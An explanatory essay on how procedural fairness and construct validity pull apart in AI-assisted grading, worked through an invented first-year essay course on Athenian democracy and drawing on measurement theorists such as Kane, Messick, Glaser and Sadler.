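# Procedural Fairness and Construct Validity in AI-Assisted Grading

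## What equal treatment and accurate measurement each ask of a grade

In AI-assisted grading, software proposes, assigns or checks the scores of student work. People judge such grading by two standards older than the software, procedural fairness and construct validity. Procedural fairness means that all students work under the same rules and the same or equivalent conditions, that the rules are open, and that students can get mistakes corrected. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of what the teacher meant to assess, such as a student's grasp of a historical period.

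A grading process can follow its procedure carefully and still measure the wrong thing. Software makes this problem worse because it can apply the same rules to thousands of essays, and people can easily mistake that consistency for accuracy. Lee, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Beyond Static Scoring*, described the problem as a tension between procedural fairness and construct validity after a small trial with university instructors.

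### From task to grade

A teacher decides what students should have learned, sets a task that lets them show it, and collects their responses under some set of conditions (at home or in a hall, with notes or without). A person or a program then gives each response a score, which is the number for that one piece of work. The grade is the result the university reports, and it may combine several scores or turn a number into a letter. The University of Luxembourg's *Fairness in Assessment* (2022), a guide to judging the university's own courses, describes a similar process and treats transparent rules, applied consistently and neutrally, as the basis of fairness throughout. An error at one step affects the steps that follow. For example, if students can complete the task by reciting, even careful marking can't turn their scores into evidence about reasoning.

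Software can enter at nearly every point:

- It can draft the criteria from the syllabus and the readings, as the system that Lee and colleagues built does.
- It can put questions to the student. *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) describes an examination in which a program holds the conversation and scores it.
- It can score the response. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the instructions to the language model (a program that produces text after learning from a great deal of it) are to pick exactly one item from each category of the marking scheme and add up the points.
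- It can write the comments that the student reads.
- It can check scores. In the same proof-based course, a third copy of the model compares the work of two others and selects the better grade and feedback.

In several of these designs, a person still decides the final grade. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) states that the model proposes a grade and the instructor remains responsible for the final one.

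### An invented course

Suppose 200 first-year students each write an 800-word essay on whether Athenian democracy was a good form of government. The question comes from a teaching unit by the Read.Inquire.Write project at the University of Michigan, which Lee and colleagues adapted for their trial, but the students and their scores are invented. Each essay receives 1 to 5 points each for claim, use of evidence and historical context, so the top score is 15.

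Ana, one of the invented students, writes briefly and plainly and reasons well. Ben writes at length and fluently, but he lists sources without connecting them to his claim. The scoring software gives Ana 9 and Ben 13 however many times the department runs it, even though Ana understands the subject better than Ben.

We know that last fact only because it is part of the example. A real department cannot directly compare Ana's understanding of Athens with her score. It has her essay, perhaps some other work, and whatever its staff remember of her in class. Most of the difficulty in auditing a grading system comes from having to infer understanding from such evidence.

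### Construct, rubric, reliability, validity

The construct is the knowledge or ability that an assessment ought to measure. In the Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (2025), Anne Davidson gives the usual example of a mathematics test with so much text that it ends up testing reading. In the invented course, the construct might be an understanding of Athenian democracy or the ability to argue a historical case in good prose. Ben's 13 looks odder under one of these constructs than under the other.

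A rubric is a written set of criteria, usually with a description of the work that earns each level. With an analytic rubric, the marker scores each criterion separately, as in the Athens course. With a holistic rubric, the marker gives one overall judgement. Di Gennaro and Brewer (2025), in *Assessing approaches to writing assessment*, compare a rubric to a checklist on a pack of paper towels that describes them as thick, absorbent and strong when wet. Whoever writes such a list is proposing a theory of what makes the product good. Similarly, someone who writes a rubric that rewards claim, evidence and context but leaves out, say, originality is proposing a theory of what makes student work good.

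Reliability is how far scores stay the same when someone repeats the scoring or another marker does it. The invented software gives each essay the same score every time, but repeated runs cannot show whether it would agree with a historian who read the same 200 essays.

An older definition of validity, which *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* takes from Kelley in 1927, was whether a test "really measures what it purports to measure". This treats validity as something a test has or lacks. The present definition comes from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, joint guidance from the American professional bodies for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME). As Shepard (2016) quotes it, validity is "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses.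 Shepard calls this the consensus definition and stresses that it combines interpretation and use in one idea, so a score can be sound for one purpose and unsound for another. Ben's 13 might be decent evidence that he needs no remedial writing class and poor evidence that he is ready for a seminar on Greek politics. Construct validity was once one type of validity among several, until Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued for a single concept that includes the others.

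Di Gennaro and Brewer describe two ways a score can miss the construct. It can cover too little of the construct (construct underrepresentation) or reflect something else (construct-irrelevant variance). If the Athens software cannot detect how Ana ties a source to her claim, it leaves out part of what the department wants to know. If it gives Ben points for length, his score rises for a reason unrelated to Athens. Both faults can affect the same pair of scores, and a reader cannot tell from the scores alone which is present.

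Equal treatment and accurate measurement support each other up to a point. If Ana's essay earned 9 on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, her grade would depend unfairly on the day, and neither number would be good evidence of her ability. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) calls agreement between markers "necessary but not sufficient", because consistent grades may still not reflect what students can do.

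### Kane's two kinds of fairness

*Validity and Fairness* (Kane, 2010, *Language Testing*) applies a distinction from due process law to tests. In American law, procedural due process concerns how an authority applies its rules, including whether it follows the same steps for everyone and gives people notice and a hearing. Substantive due process concerns whether the rules themselves are reasonable. For example, an office that licenses barbers might give every applicant the same form, waiting time and hearing, but reject anyone who fails an algebra paper. The algebra requirement would be indefensible even though the office followed the same steps for everyone.

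On Kane's account, procedural fairness in testing means that test takers sit the same test or equivalent ones, under the same or equivalent conditions, and that markers evaluate their work by the same rules. Substantive fairness means that the interpretation of the scores, and any decision based on them, is reasonable and equally appropriate for all test takers. Conditions can be equivalent without being identical. For example, giving a student with poor sight the paper in large print changes the conditions but not the construct being measured.

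Kane concludes that procedural fairness is necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary because if Ana had two hours for her essay and Ben had two weeks, nobody could compare their scores of 9 and 13. Davidson's wordy mathematics test shows why it is not sufficient. Even if every student sits the same paper for the same time and is marked with the same answer key, a low score will still reflect weak mathematics for one student and weak English for another.

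Substantive fairness overlaps heavily with validity, but it adds a comparison between students. Scores in the invented course might track understanding well for 180 students and badly for the 20 who write as Ana does. A single validity figure for the whole class could still look good, even though the scores would not mean the same thing for everyone.

Davidson compared two editions of the *Standards* and found that the 1999 text put fairness mostly outside the test developer's job because there was little agreement about what it was. The 2014 text treats fairness as a foundation alongside validity and reliability, and its definition includes the condition that scores mean the same thing for all test takers. The *Standards* are being revised, and AERA invited members' views on the revision at its 2026 meeting. Definitions of fairness still vary. Di Gennaro and Brewer list accounts ranging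 from the absence of bias against particular people or groups, where they place Kane's article, to accounts broad enough to include both validity and justice. Kane's division is useful for auditing a grading system because its two halves require different evidence. Logs and written rules can show that everyone got the same treatment, but not that the treatment made sense.

### Leventhal's six rules

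Social psychology offers a fuller account of procedural fairness than the sameness discussed so far. Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, studied how groups and organisations hand out rewards, and proposed six rules by which people judge whether a procedure is fair. The table lists the rules as Tyler (1988) summarised them in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, next to the invented scores.

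| Rule | What it requires | Ana's 9 and Ben's 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | Met: same rules, same result on every run |
| Bias suppression | No favouritism or other outside bias | Met as regards persons; doubtful if the software favours long essays |
| Accuracy | Decisions of high quality | Not met: Ana understands more and scores less |
| Correctability | A way to correct unfair or inaccurate decisions | Depends on what an appeal consists of |
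| Representation | A part in the process for those it affects | Depends on whether students can state their case |
| Ethicality | Accord with general standards of fairness and morality | Depends, among other things, on whether students know that software scores them |

Software that is only consistent therefore satisfies one of Leventhal's rules and may or may not satisfy the others. Accuracy is also one of the rules, so part of the conflict between fairness and measurement lies within procedural fairness itself. How large a part depends on what accuracy means. Tyler defines it as the ability of a procedure to reach solutions of objectively high quality, which gives Ana a procedural complaint. Rasooli, Zandi and DeLuca (2019), in *Conceptualizing Fairness in Classroom Assessment*, apply Leventhal's rules to teaching and take accuracy to mean that the teacher carries out classroom procedures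 correctly. On that reading the software may have done nothing wrong, because it followed the rubric and added up the points. Tyler's stricter reading is the better guide for an audit, since the looser one would let a department certify a procedure without examining its results.

Correctability also requires a reason, independent of the scorer, to think a score is wrong. If Ana's appeal consists only of running the software again, the software will return 9 again.

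Leventhal's rules describe what people regard as fair, and students can be mistaken about what is fair. Still, their judgements matter to a university that wants them to accept their grades, and consistency weighs heavily in those judgements. Tyler reports four studies of Leventhal's rules, all of which found consistency to be the main criterion. But in Tyler's own interviews with 652 Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, seven factors independently contributed to whether people thought the authorities had acted fairly. These included the quality of the decisions and the chance to correct errors, but not consistency. A likely reason is that people stopped by the police seldom know how the police treated others. Students can compare their treatment more easily, as Ana and Ben can by laying their essays side by side. But if a scorer is consistent, many such comparisons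 between similar essays will not reveal what it gets wrong about both.

### How the two aims come apart

Equal treatment needs criteria that everyone can read and every marker can apply alike, but some of what a historian values in an essay is hard to put into words. Any two markers, or any program, will apply "Cites at least four sources" identically. "Uses the sources to support the claim" is much closer to what separates Ana from Ben, but two careful markers will sometimes disagree about it. A department that wants uniform scores always has a reason to prefer the countable wording, and each move toward it can leave out a little of the construct. Dropping written criteria would not solve this problem. Di Gennaro and Brewer hold that the most serious threats to validity arise when nobody has defined the construct and markers work without a rubric.

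A different trouble comes from errors that never vary. Write a score as X = T + b + e, where T is the score that the student's understanding merits, b is an error that recurs on every run, and e is an error that changes from run to run. Averaging many runs shrinks e towards zero and leaves b exactly where it was. In the invented course e is already zero. The gap between the two students is then

(T for Ben − T for Ana) + (b for Ben − b for Ana) = 13 − 9 = 4.

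Ana understands the subject better, so the first bracket is negative and the second must be larger than 4. This means the software's fixed error favours Ben by more than four points out of fifteen, and repeat runs will not reveal it.

So a rule applied to everyone can still produce different errors for different students. A flat bonus of three points on all 200 essays would keep the students in the same order, though it would lift some of them over a pass mark, whereas a bonus for length moves Ben past Ana. *Can AI Grade Like a Human?*, a study of university coursework, found both kinds of error. The AI inflated scores by 2.71 to 3.32 points, and it also scored weaker work too high and stronger work too low, which squeezed the students together. Its agreement with one human marker was close to chance (a kappa of 0.017, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and its agreement with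 another was moderate (0.367). The size of the error therefore depends partly on which marker is taken as the standard, which is a reason to be cautious about any single figure of this kind.

Accuracy can also conflict with uniformity when it requires evidence about one particular student. Suppose Ana's seminar teacher has heard her criticize the case for Athenian democracy well in class and raises her score from 9 to 12. The new score is probably more accurate, but it relies on evidence that most of the other 199 students had no comparable chance to provide. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* warns that teachers who grade their own students easily give credit for understanding they know the students have but the work did not demonstrate. Judges face a similar problem. Tyler cites research on sentencing which argues that magistrates can fit a punishment to the individual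 offender only if they are free to give very different sentences for the same crime. The teacher could instead offer all 200 students a short conversation about their essays. Everyone would then have the same opportunity, but asking why he listed his sources would be useful for Ben and not for Ana, and students who answer different questions have not, strictly speaking, taken the same test.

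## Stating what the grade is meant to show

Whether Ana's seminar teacher was right to raise her 9 to a 12 depends on what the department means by the number. If the grade measures the quality of the essay, the teacher was wrong, because the essay didn't change. If it measures how well Ana understands Athenian democracy, the essay was one piece of evidence and the seminar was another. A department that hasn't settled this can't say whether the teacher corrected an error or introduced one, and it has nothing to test its software against. So someone should write down what the grade means before anyone drafts criteria or chooses a scorer.

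For the invented course, a usable statement might read:

> A student who scores 13 or more out of 15 can take a position on whether Athenian democracy was a good form of government, explain how particular sources support that position, and interpret those sources in light of conditions in Athens at the time. The student could do the same for other questions about Athenian politics. The department will use the score to decide who may join the second-year seminar on Greek politics.

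The first sentence describes an ability, the second extends it beyond this essay, and the third commits the department to a use of the grade. Any of them could be false while the others were true. Ben scored 13, so the department is claiming that he can explain how sources support a position, which is the one thing his essay fails to do.

### Messick's six aspects

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, set out the unified account of validity in a 1989 chapter and restated it in his 1995 article. He treats a statement like the one above as a scientific hypothesis. Evidence can support it, but someone also has to rule out rival hypotheses, such as "students with 13 or more write fluently". Messick distinguishes six aspects of validity, which a department can use as a checklist of the evidence it might need.

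The content aspect concerns whether the task covers the right material in the right proportions. If the unit spent half its time on slavery and the exclusion of women, and a student can write a top essay without mentioning either, the task has missed part of what the department taught. The substantive aspect concerns whether students do the thinking the task is supposed to require. A student writing an essay at home might weigh sources or might rearrange a model answer. Messick suggests checking this by asking people to think aloud as they work.

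The structural aspect is about how points combine. Adding up claim, evidence and context assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another, which a historian might dispute. Generalizability is the extent to which a conclusion holds for other tasks, occasions, markers and groups of students. One essay on one question is weak evidence of how a student would do on "other questions about Athenian politics", and Messick accepts that long tasks give more depth but less breadth. For the external aspect, the department would check that scores correlate much more strongly with other measures, such as marks on a source-analysis exercise, than with word count.

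The consequential aspect of validity covers the effects of using the scores, intended or not. For example, the seminar might admit Ben and turn Ana away, and next year's students might notice and start padding their essays. For Messick, a bad outcome counts against validity only when it results from a fault in the measurement, which is a narrower test than people often assume. If the department turned away students who really couldn't work with sources, some people might still object to the admissions policy, but that wouldn't count against the scores' validity.

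Messick does not require every kind of evidence every time, but he expects a reason for whatever is missing. It is easy to match a system to his list without collecting the evidence. Lee and colleagues match their system to Messick's aspects of validity. They credit the automated scoring with content validity and internal structure, and the follow-up questions with evidence about students' thinking, generalizability and consequences. This is a reasonable plan for where evidence could come from, but instructors wrote the answers used in the trial, so it could not show how students think or what happens to them afterwards.

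### Two ways for the statement to fail

Messick holds that every assessment has both construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. Underrepresentation can enter through the criteria, before any software is involved. Suppose the Athens criteria give credit for the number of sources but none for noticing that an opponent of democracy wrote one of them. The scores then leave out a skill that the department wanted to assess.

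Messick describes two kinds of construct-irrelevant variance. Irrelevant difficulty makes some scores too low, as when a student who has only recently begun writing in English understands the historical context but loses points for explaining it awkwardly. Irrelevant easiness makes others too high, as when a student has already written on the same question at school. Messick describes this variance as reliable, which makes it part of the fixed error b in the earlier equation.

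The statement determines what counts as irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which looks irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of what American mathematics teachers' standards call "mathematical power". Ben's fluency should earn him nothing here because the statement above does not mention prose. A department can choose whether to count fluency, but it needs to decide before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to define the construct as whatever the software gave high scores for.

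### Kane's chain from essay to decision

A checklist does not show which evidence to collect first. Michael Kane, whose distinction between procedural and substantive fairness appeared earlier, treats the question as a chain of inferences, each depending on the one before. Burstein and LaFlair (2024), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, summarise the minimum he requires as three inferences: scoring, generalization and extrapolation. With the decision added as a fourth, Ben's chain is as follows.

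1. Scoring: from Ben's essay to the number 13. This assumes that the criteria suit the task and that the software applied them correctly and without bias.
2. Generalization: from 13 on this essay to roughly 13 on similar essays, on other days, with other scorers.
3. Extrapolation: from essays like this one to arguing from sources about Athenian politics elsewhere, including aloud in a seminar.
4. Decision: from that ability to a place in the seminar. This assumes that students who have the ability will profit from the seminar and that those without it would not.

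Burstein and LaFlair stress that if an early link has no support, the argument doesn't hold, however good the evidence for the later links. In Ben's case the first link fails. Yet a department is likely to start by testing the second, because running the software twice is easy, and the result will be encouraging. Ben may well earn 13 on every essay he writes that year, because his essays are always long.

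Carol Chapelle and colleagues addressed this gap when they applied Kane's approach to the TOEFL, a test of English for university applicants. They used six inferences. One of those they added, explanation, falls between generalization and extrapolation and requires evidence that the consistent performance comes from the construct rather than from something else that is equally consistent. Ben's 13s would support the generalization inference but not the explanation inference.

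Kane's method depends on someone thinking of the right assumptions. Messick points out that Kane's 1992 illustration, a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus, covered seven assumptions but left out the structural one, which matters because a total score lets strength in some algebra skills hide weakness in others. The Athens total has the same flaw. Claim and context can contribute at most 10 points together, so Ben's 13 means that the software gave him at least 3 out of 5 for evidence. The department could require at least 4 for evidence as well as 13 overall. That would keep Ben out if his evidence score was 3, but not if it was 4 or 5.

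### Glaser and the thinking behind a score

In his 1963 article *Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes*, the psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished two kinds of measurement. A norm-referenced score places a student relative to other students. For example, it might show that Ben did better than 170 of the 200 students in his course, which could be true even if none of them understood Athens. A criterion-referenced score places the student on a scale from no proficiency to perfect performance, so that a reader can tell what the student is able to do. A mark out of 15 is criterion-referenced only if the department can describe what a student with 13 can do. Otherwise, it shows only that a 13 is better than a 12.

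American schools made slow progress in this direction. Glaser and Silver (1994), in *Assessment, Testing, and Instruction*, attribute this to achievement tests having borrowed their methods from tests built to select people, without a theory of what competence in a subject consists of. Glaser's work tried to supply such a theory and then to check real assessments against it. Glaser, Raghavan and Baxter (1992), in *Cognitive Theory as the Basis for Design of Innovative Assessment*, used the term "cognitive validity" for the match between the thinking that test developers intend to draw out and the thinking that students do. They also asked whether students could get the right answer with very little understanding of the concepts behind it.

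Some could. Baxter, Glaser and Raghavan (1994), in *Analysis of Cognitive Demand in Selected Alternative Science Assessments*, studied written science questions that Connecticut had developed for students in their second-last year of school. For each topic a teacher drew a concept map, a diagram of the core concepts with labelled links between them. To score an answer, the teacher ticked off the concepts and links that the student had mentioned and worked out two ratios:

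size = core concepts mentioned ÷ core concepts on the map

strength = valid links made ÷ links possible among the concepts mentioned

A grid turned the pair into a score from 1 to 5, and strength was supposed to show how coherent the student's knowledge was.

In one question, students had to say what they would want blood checked for before a transfusion, and why. Baxter and colleagues work through the answer that blood should be checked for diseases such as HIV, syphilis and hepatitis B. The answer mentions four of the ten concepts and makes all three possible links, so it counts as "partial" in size and "strong" in strength. The grid converts this to a 3, even though the answer explains nothing. Most of the links on the map were of the type "such as" or "is checked for", so naming an example counted as making a connection.

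The researchers interviewed twelve students and rated how well each written answer explained its subject. On the blood question, ten of the twelve were scored as strong on the strength criterion, although the researchers classed half of the twelve answers as nonexplanations. The only student whose explanation they rated as good received a 3, while a student with a partial explanation received a 4. Because the sample was small and the researchers' own ratings were the standard, these counts can't establish how common the problem is. But the formula itself is flawed, since a short list of examples can earn full marks for strength.

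The problem with a companion question, about digesting a piece of bread, was instead the task itself. Eight of the twelve students described the route that food takes through the body, but the map expected an account of how cells turn sugar into usable energy, and all eight scored zero. The procedure was fair in that the teachers treated the eight alike, but the zeros gave them no information about what the students knew of digestion.

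Another Connecticut task was even more like Ben's essay. Students experimented with paper models of a spinning maple seed and then explained the advantages and disadvantages of using models, with examples from their own models. The scoring guide gave top marks for any two advantages and two disadvantages and did not mention the examples.

Scores and thinking matched better in a California task called Electric Mysteries. Thirty-one fifth-grade children, who had just finished an eight-week unit on circuits, had to work out what was inside six sealed boxes (a wire, a bulb, two batteries, a battery and a bulb, or nothing) by connecting each box to batteries and bulbs. They earned a point for a box only if they named its contents and drew a circuit that could have revealed them. The researchers had the children talk aloud as they worked. Those who scored 5 or 6 typically connected a bulb first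 and added a battery only if the bulb had not shown what was inside, and they could explain a circuit as a closed path. The five who scored 0 or 1 began without a plan, and two of them could not say what a circuit was. The match was weaker in the middle of the scale, where some children had a good method but a poor plan and others had the reverse, so a teacher could not tell from a score of 3 what a child lacked.

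Baxter and colleagues drew three recommendations for scoring from these cases. The criteria should match what the task asks for. The completeness and coherence of an explanation should count for more than the number of statements or key words in it. Scores should also reflect how the student reached the answer. They warn that scoring whatever is easiest to count will "sabotage efforts to measure higher order thinking skills". A department can follow the first two recommendations for the Athens essay by asking students to explain why each source supports their claim and giving credit for the explanation. It can't easily follow the third, since a finished essay shows little of how the student wrote it.

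### Cognition, observation and interpretation

Glaser and James Pellegrino chaired the committee that wrote *Knowing What Students Know*, which the US National Research Council published in 2001. The book describes every assessment as a triangle. Its corners are cognition, observation and interpretation. Cognition is a theory of how students come to know the subject, observation is the set of tasks that should bring out evidence of that knowledge, and interpretation is the method for drawing conclusions about the student from that evidence. The corners have to fit together, and a designer who has never thought about one of them has still made assumptions about it.

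For the Athens essay, the cognition corner might be the claim that beginners treat sources as collections of facts while stronger students treat them as testimony. A beginner quotes Pericles' funeral speech as a description of Athens, while a stronger student notices that Pericles is praising the city to the families of its war dead. Glaser and Baxter (2000), in *Assessing Active Knowledge*, describe the contrast more generally, saying that people with fragmented knowledge explain by stating a single fact or describing superficial features, while people with organised knowledge give principled and coherent explanations. The observation corner would then need a task that reveals this difference, such as one with two sources that disagree. Interpretation would need criteria, and a scorer, able to detect it.

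Grading software is used almost entirely to interpret students' answers, so a better scorer cannot make up for a question that lets students do well by summarising.

### What *Assessment in Transition* supports

Lee and colleagues also cite Glaser when they define fairness as ensuring that all students have an equal opportunity to demonstrate their learning. The source is *Assessment in Transition* (Glaser, Linn and Bohrnstedt, 1997), which they misdate as 2001 at one point, possibly because they confused it with *Knowing What Students Know*.

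The work is an odd authority for a definition of fairness. It is the final report of a National Academy of Education panel on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey that tracks what American students know. Its published summary argues that the country should redefine achievement around what students need to know and be able to do in the twenty-first century. Its chapter titles are about what the survey should measure and how to inform the public. Lawton (1997), in *Broaden Achievement Definition for NAEP, Panel Urges*, lists recommendations to assess group work, to use computers for creating and scoring exercises, and to research adaptations for students with disabilities. The last comes closest to equal opportunity, but only as a topic for research. None of this defines fairness, though it does support a warning against defining the construct too narrowly.

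Messick provides a firmer basis for the idea of equal opportunity, so it doesn't need this citation. He holds that an assessment should not cause low scores by leaving out something that would have let people show their competence, or by including something that gets in their way. By that standard, if the software overlooks brief reasoning, Ana had less chance than Ben to show what she knew.

### Two objections

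In *Consequential Validity: Right Concern, Wrong Concept* (1997), James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing, accepted that someone should look into the consequences of testing but denied that they have anything to do with validity. For Popham, validity is the accuracy of the conclusions people draw from scores. Suppose the Athens scores tracked understanding perfectly and the university used them to allocate dormitory rooms. The policy would be absurd, but the students with high scores would still understand Athens. Calling the scores invalid because of the policy would only confuse people about what was wrong.

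Messick's position is closer to this than it first appears, since he counts bad consequences against validity only when a measurement fault caused them. Popham could reply that only the fault then matters to validity. But people often find the fault through its consequences. If seminar teachers report that the students admitted with 13s can't discuss a source, the department has evidence that its scoring may be at fault. Shepard has another reason for examining particular uses in validation, which is that designers always build a test for a purpose. Shepard also thinks Messick caused some of the trouble himself by presenting validity as a matrix of four cells, which separates evidence from consequences and interpretation from use when they are intertwined.

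The dispute matters more to a testing company, which can report a score and disclaim responsibility for how it is used, than to a university department that both sets the essay and decides who joins the seminar. Popham's distinction is still useful in the written statement, because stating the use in a separate sentence, as above, makes it easier to tell whether the description of the student or the decision was at fault.

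Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden made a deeper objection in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the test, regardless of the evidence anyone has gathered, and Messick and Kane have confused validity with the process of establishing it. A well-argued chain of inferences can still be wrong, and correlations don't establish validity either. If diligent students both write more and understand more, a program that only counted words might rank most of the 200 essays as a historian would, even though the students' understanding caused none of the scores.

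One reply is that "understanding of Athenian democracy" may not be something that causes scores. The department built it from claim, evidence and context because it teaches those, and it could have chosen differently. Borsboom and colleagues could answer that the department should then measure the parts separately. This is reasonable advice, and we have already seen one drawback of adding them up in the total of 15. The other reply is that nobody can see causes directly, so evidence that understanding produces the scores will look much like what Messick asked for under the substantive aspect and what Baxter and colleagues collected in their interviews.

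Their definition is therefore hard to adopt as a complete account of what a course grade means, but it suggests a sharper test of a scorer than whether its scores agree with a marker's. Someone could add sentences to Ben's essay that connect each source to his claim, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the score is still 13.

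## Writing the criteria

Adding sentences that connect Ben's sources to his claim should raise his score only if the criteria give credit for that connection. Whoever writes the rubric decides this, usually before any student starts an essay.

### The parts of a rubric

Besides its criteria and their levels, a full analytic rubric has weights, which set how much each criterion adds to the total, and sample answers, which show what work at a given level looks like. The Athens rubric weights its three criteria equally, so

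total = claim + evidence + context.

Each part affects both how closely markers' scores agree and how much of the construct those scores cover, often in opposite directions. A fourth criterion, for noticing who wrote a source, would cover more of what historians do but give markers one more thing to disagree about. Levels involve a similar trade-off. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) distinguishes between levels that state an amount (from almost none to an extremely high degree) and levels that describe typical features of the work. An amount is quick to write and fits any essay, but each marker has to decide alone how much is a lot. A description gives markers something to look for, but an essay may match the description for 5 in one paragraph and for 2 in the next.

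Using fewer levels makes exact agreement easier. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a language model judged 100 synthetic chatbot conversations against six criteria. On the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, the model matched the reference label 87% of the time. On the four criteria with ordered levels, it matched between 38% and 58% of the time, though it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Part of that gap exists because a guess between two labels is right more often than a guess among five, and Rao and Callison-Burch don't conclude that yes-or-no criteria are more reliable in general. Still, one-level errors matter when a department adds up the scores. A marker who is one level too generous on each Athens criterion turns a 10 into a 13, the mark that admits a student to the seminar.

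### Wording the evidence criterion

Suppose the department wrote its evidence criterion so that anybody could apply it, giving 5 for three or more sources, 3 for two, and 1 for one or none. Ben cites seven sources and earns 5, while Ana cites two and earns 3. The department could instead write the criterion as "uses the sources to support the claim", with levels from "lists sources" to "explains how each source bears on the claim, including any that count against it". The invented scores for claim and context are the same under both wordings.

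| Evidence criterion | Ana (claim + evidence + context) | Ben (claim + evidence + context) |
|---|---|---|
| Cites three sources | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 4 + 5 + 4 = 13 |
| Uses the sources to support the claim | 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 | 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 |

The second wording puts the two students in the right order, but only narrowly, and only if the marker reads the essays as the department intended. Another careful marker might think that Ben's seven sources obviously support his claim, even though he never says how, and give him 4. His total would then be 12, putting him back ahead of Ana.

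Giving a poor criterion more weight doesn't fix it, because this only increases the reward for whatever the wording already favors. If the department doubled the weight of evidence, making the total 20, Ben would lead by 18 to 12 under the countable wording and Ana would lead by 16 to 12 under the other wording.

A middle course is to break the harder judgement into yes-or-no questions. For each source, does the student say what it shows? Does the student say why that matters for the claim? These questions are easier to apply consistently than a five-level scale and much closer to the construct than a count. However, a student can earn the points by writing "this shows that my claim is correct" after every quotation.

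Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, include this weakness, which they term hackability, among nine ways for a rubric to fail. Others are missing criteria, redundant criteria, subjective language and weights that don't match importance. To measure whether a criterion belongs, they use a ratio that Lawshe proposed in 1975. N experts each vote on whether the criterion is essential, and

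ratio = (votes for essential − N/2) ÷ (N/2).

The ratio runs from −1 to 1. If four of five historians thought "uses the sources to support the claim" was essential, that criterion would score (4 − 2.5) ÷ 2.5 = 0.6. If only one of the five thought "cites three sources" was essential, it would score −0.6.

Aich and colleagues, most of whom work at Snorkel AI, then compared these votes with the weights in 48 rubrics that human experts had written. In 10 of them, the criteria that the panel considered less essential had the heavier weights. The rubrics were for judging the work of AI agents, and a language model played the experts on the panel, so we can't infer from this count how often university rubrics have this fault. But five colleagues in a department can vote on three criteria in a few minutes, and the vote would probably have eliminated the source count before any student saw it.

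Asking a chatbot to inspect the rubric is a poorer check. Aich and colleagues gave a strong language model a task and a rubric and asked it to name the fault, if there was one. It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound.

### What the total leaves out

An Athens total of 15 can arise in only one way, with 5 on every criterion, but a total of 13 can arise in six ways and a total of 9 in nineteen. Two markers can therefore both give an essay 9 while disagreeing on every criterion. Sadler points out that this accounts for some of the agreement researchers find on totals. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of student answers in critical online reasoning, reports that human raters disagreed on most of the criteria for the economics task but agreed more on the overall result. That may be tolerable for a grade, but it is worse for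 feedback, because a student who reads "evidence: 2" will work on evidence, when another marker might have taken the points off somewhere else.

A total mark also lets strength on one criterion hide weakness on another, and a department can guard against this by setting a minimum mark for evidence. Sadler describes several such rules but doubts that any would be elaborate enough to match what experienced markers do, since markers may use different rules at different grades without noticing.

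A more serious problem is that some merits don't belong to any single criterion. Suppose Ana quotes a critic of democracy, explains in half a sentence that he was a wealthy man who had lost influence to the assembly, and uses his complaint as evidence that the assembly really held power. Her argument combines claim, evidence and context, but the rubric scores each separately and gives her 2 for context because she wrote so little of it. Sadler counts fifteen possible pairings among six criteria, any of which might matter to the quality of a particular essay, and a simple sum of scores leaves them out.

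Rewording a criterion can make it cover a pairing, as "Uses the sources to support the claim" does for two of the three. But then the criteria overlap. A student whose claim is muddled loses points for the claim and again for the evidence, since no source can clearly support a muddled claim. The countable rule was independent of the other criteria because it had so little to do with the argument.

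### Sadler's argument

Sadler argues in the 2009 article that any fixed list of criteria, applied with any fixed rule, is indeterminate, meaning it can't always produce the right grade for a complex piece of work, however clearly someone writes it.

Published essay rubrics typically have between six and twelve criteria, but Sadler once collected more than fifty from such lists and didn't exhaust the supply. A dozen criteria are therefore only a sample, and when markers apply the same sample to every essay, some essays will have important merits or faults that fall outside it. A longer list helps less than one might hope, partly because experienced markers recognise some qualities that they can't put into words, and partly because more criteria are harder to combine into a judgement of the whole. Sadler concludes that even flawless marking would give many works a different grade under an analytic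 scheme than under a holistic one, and that the holistic grade would be truer because it can take more into account.

A student in the Athens course might argue that the question has no single answer, because "good" meant one thing for a citizen and another for a slave. If this is the best of the 200 essays but no criterion rewards challenging the question, a marker who follows the rubric strictly gives it 11. According to Sadler, many teachers would instead raise the scores for claim and context until the total matched their overall opinion, and would prefer not to discuss it afterwards. A program that applied the rubric as written would not adjust the scores (whether language models work that way is a question for the choice of scorer), so moving to software can expose gaps in the rubric that human markers had been quietly filling.

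Sadler also suggests testing a list of criteria by looking for an outstanding piece of work that doesn't excel on every criterion, and for a piece that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. If people who try hard can find neither, the list is probably sufficient. The department could run this test on last year's essays, and under the countable wording it would soon find a case like Ben's.

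Departments have two reasons to be cautious about following Sadler here. The evidence for the anomalies comes from conversations with academics across many subjects, without counts, so "many works" is a conjecture. It is also doubtful that a fuller judgment is a truer one, because a marker who is free to consider anything may consider the student's manners or the quality of the previous essay. Sadler concedes this, listing the known faults of traditional holistic marking, from fatigue to bias by race and gender, and says that the traditional methods are not good enough to return to.

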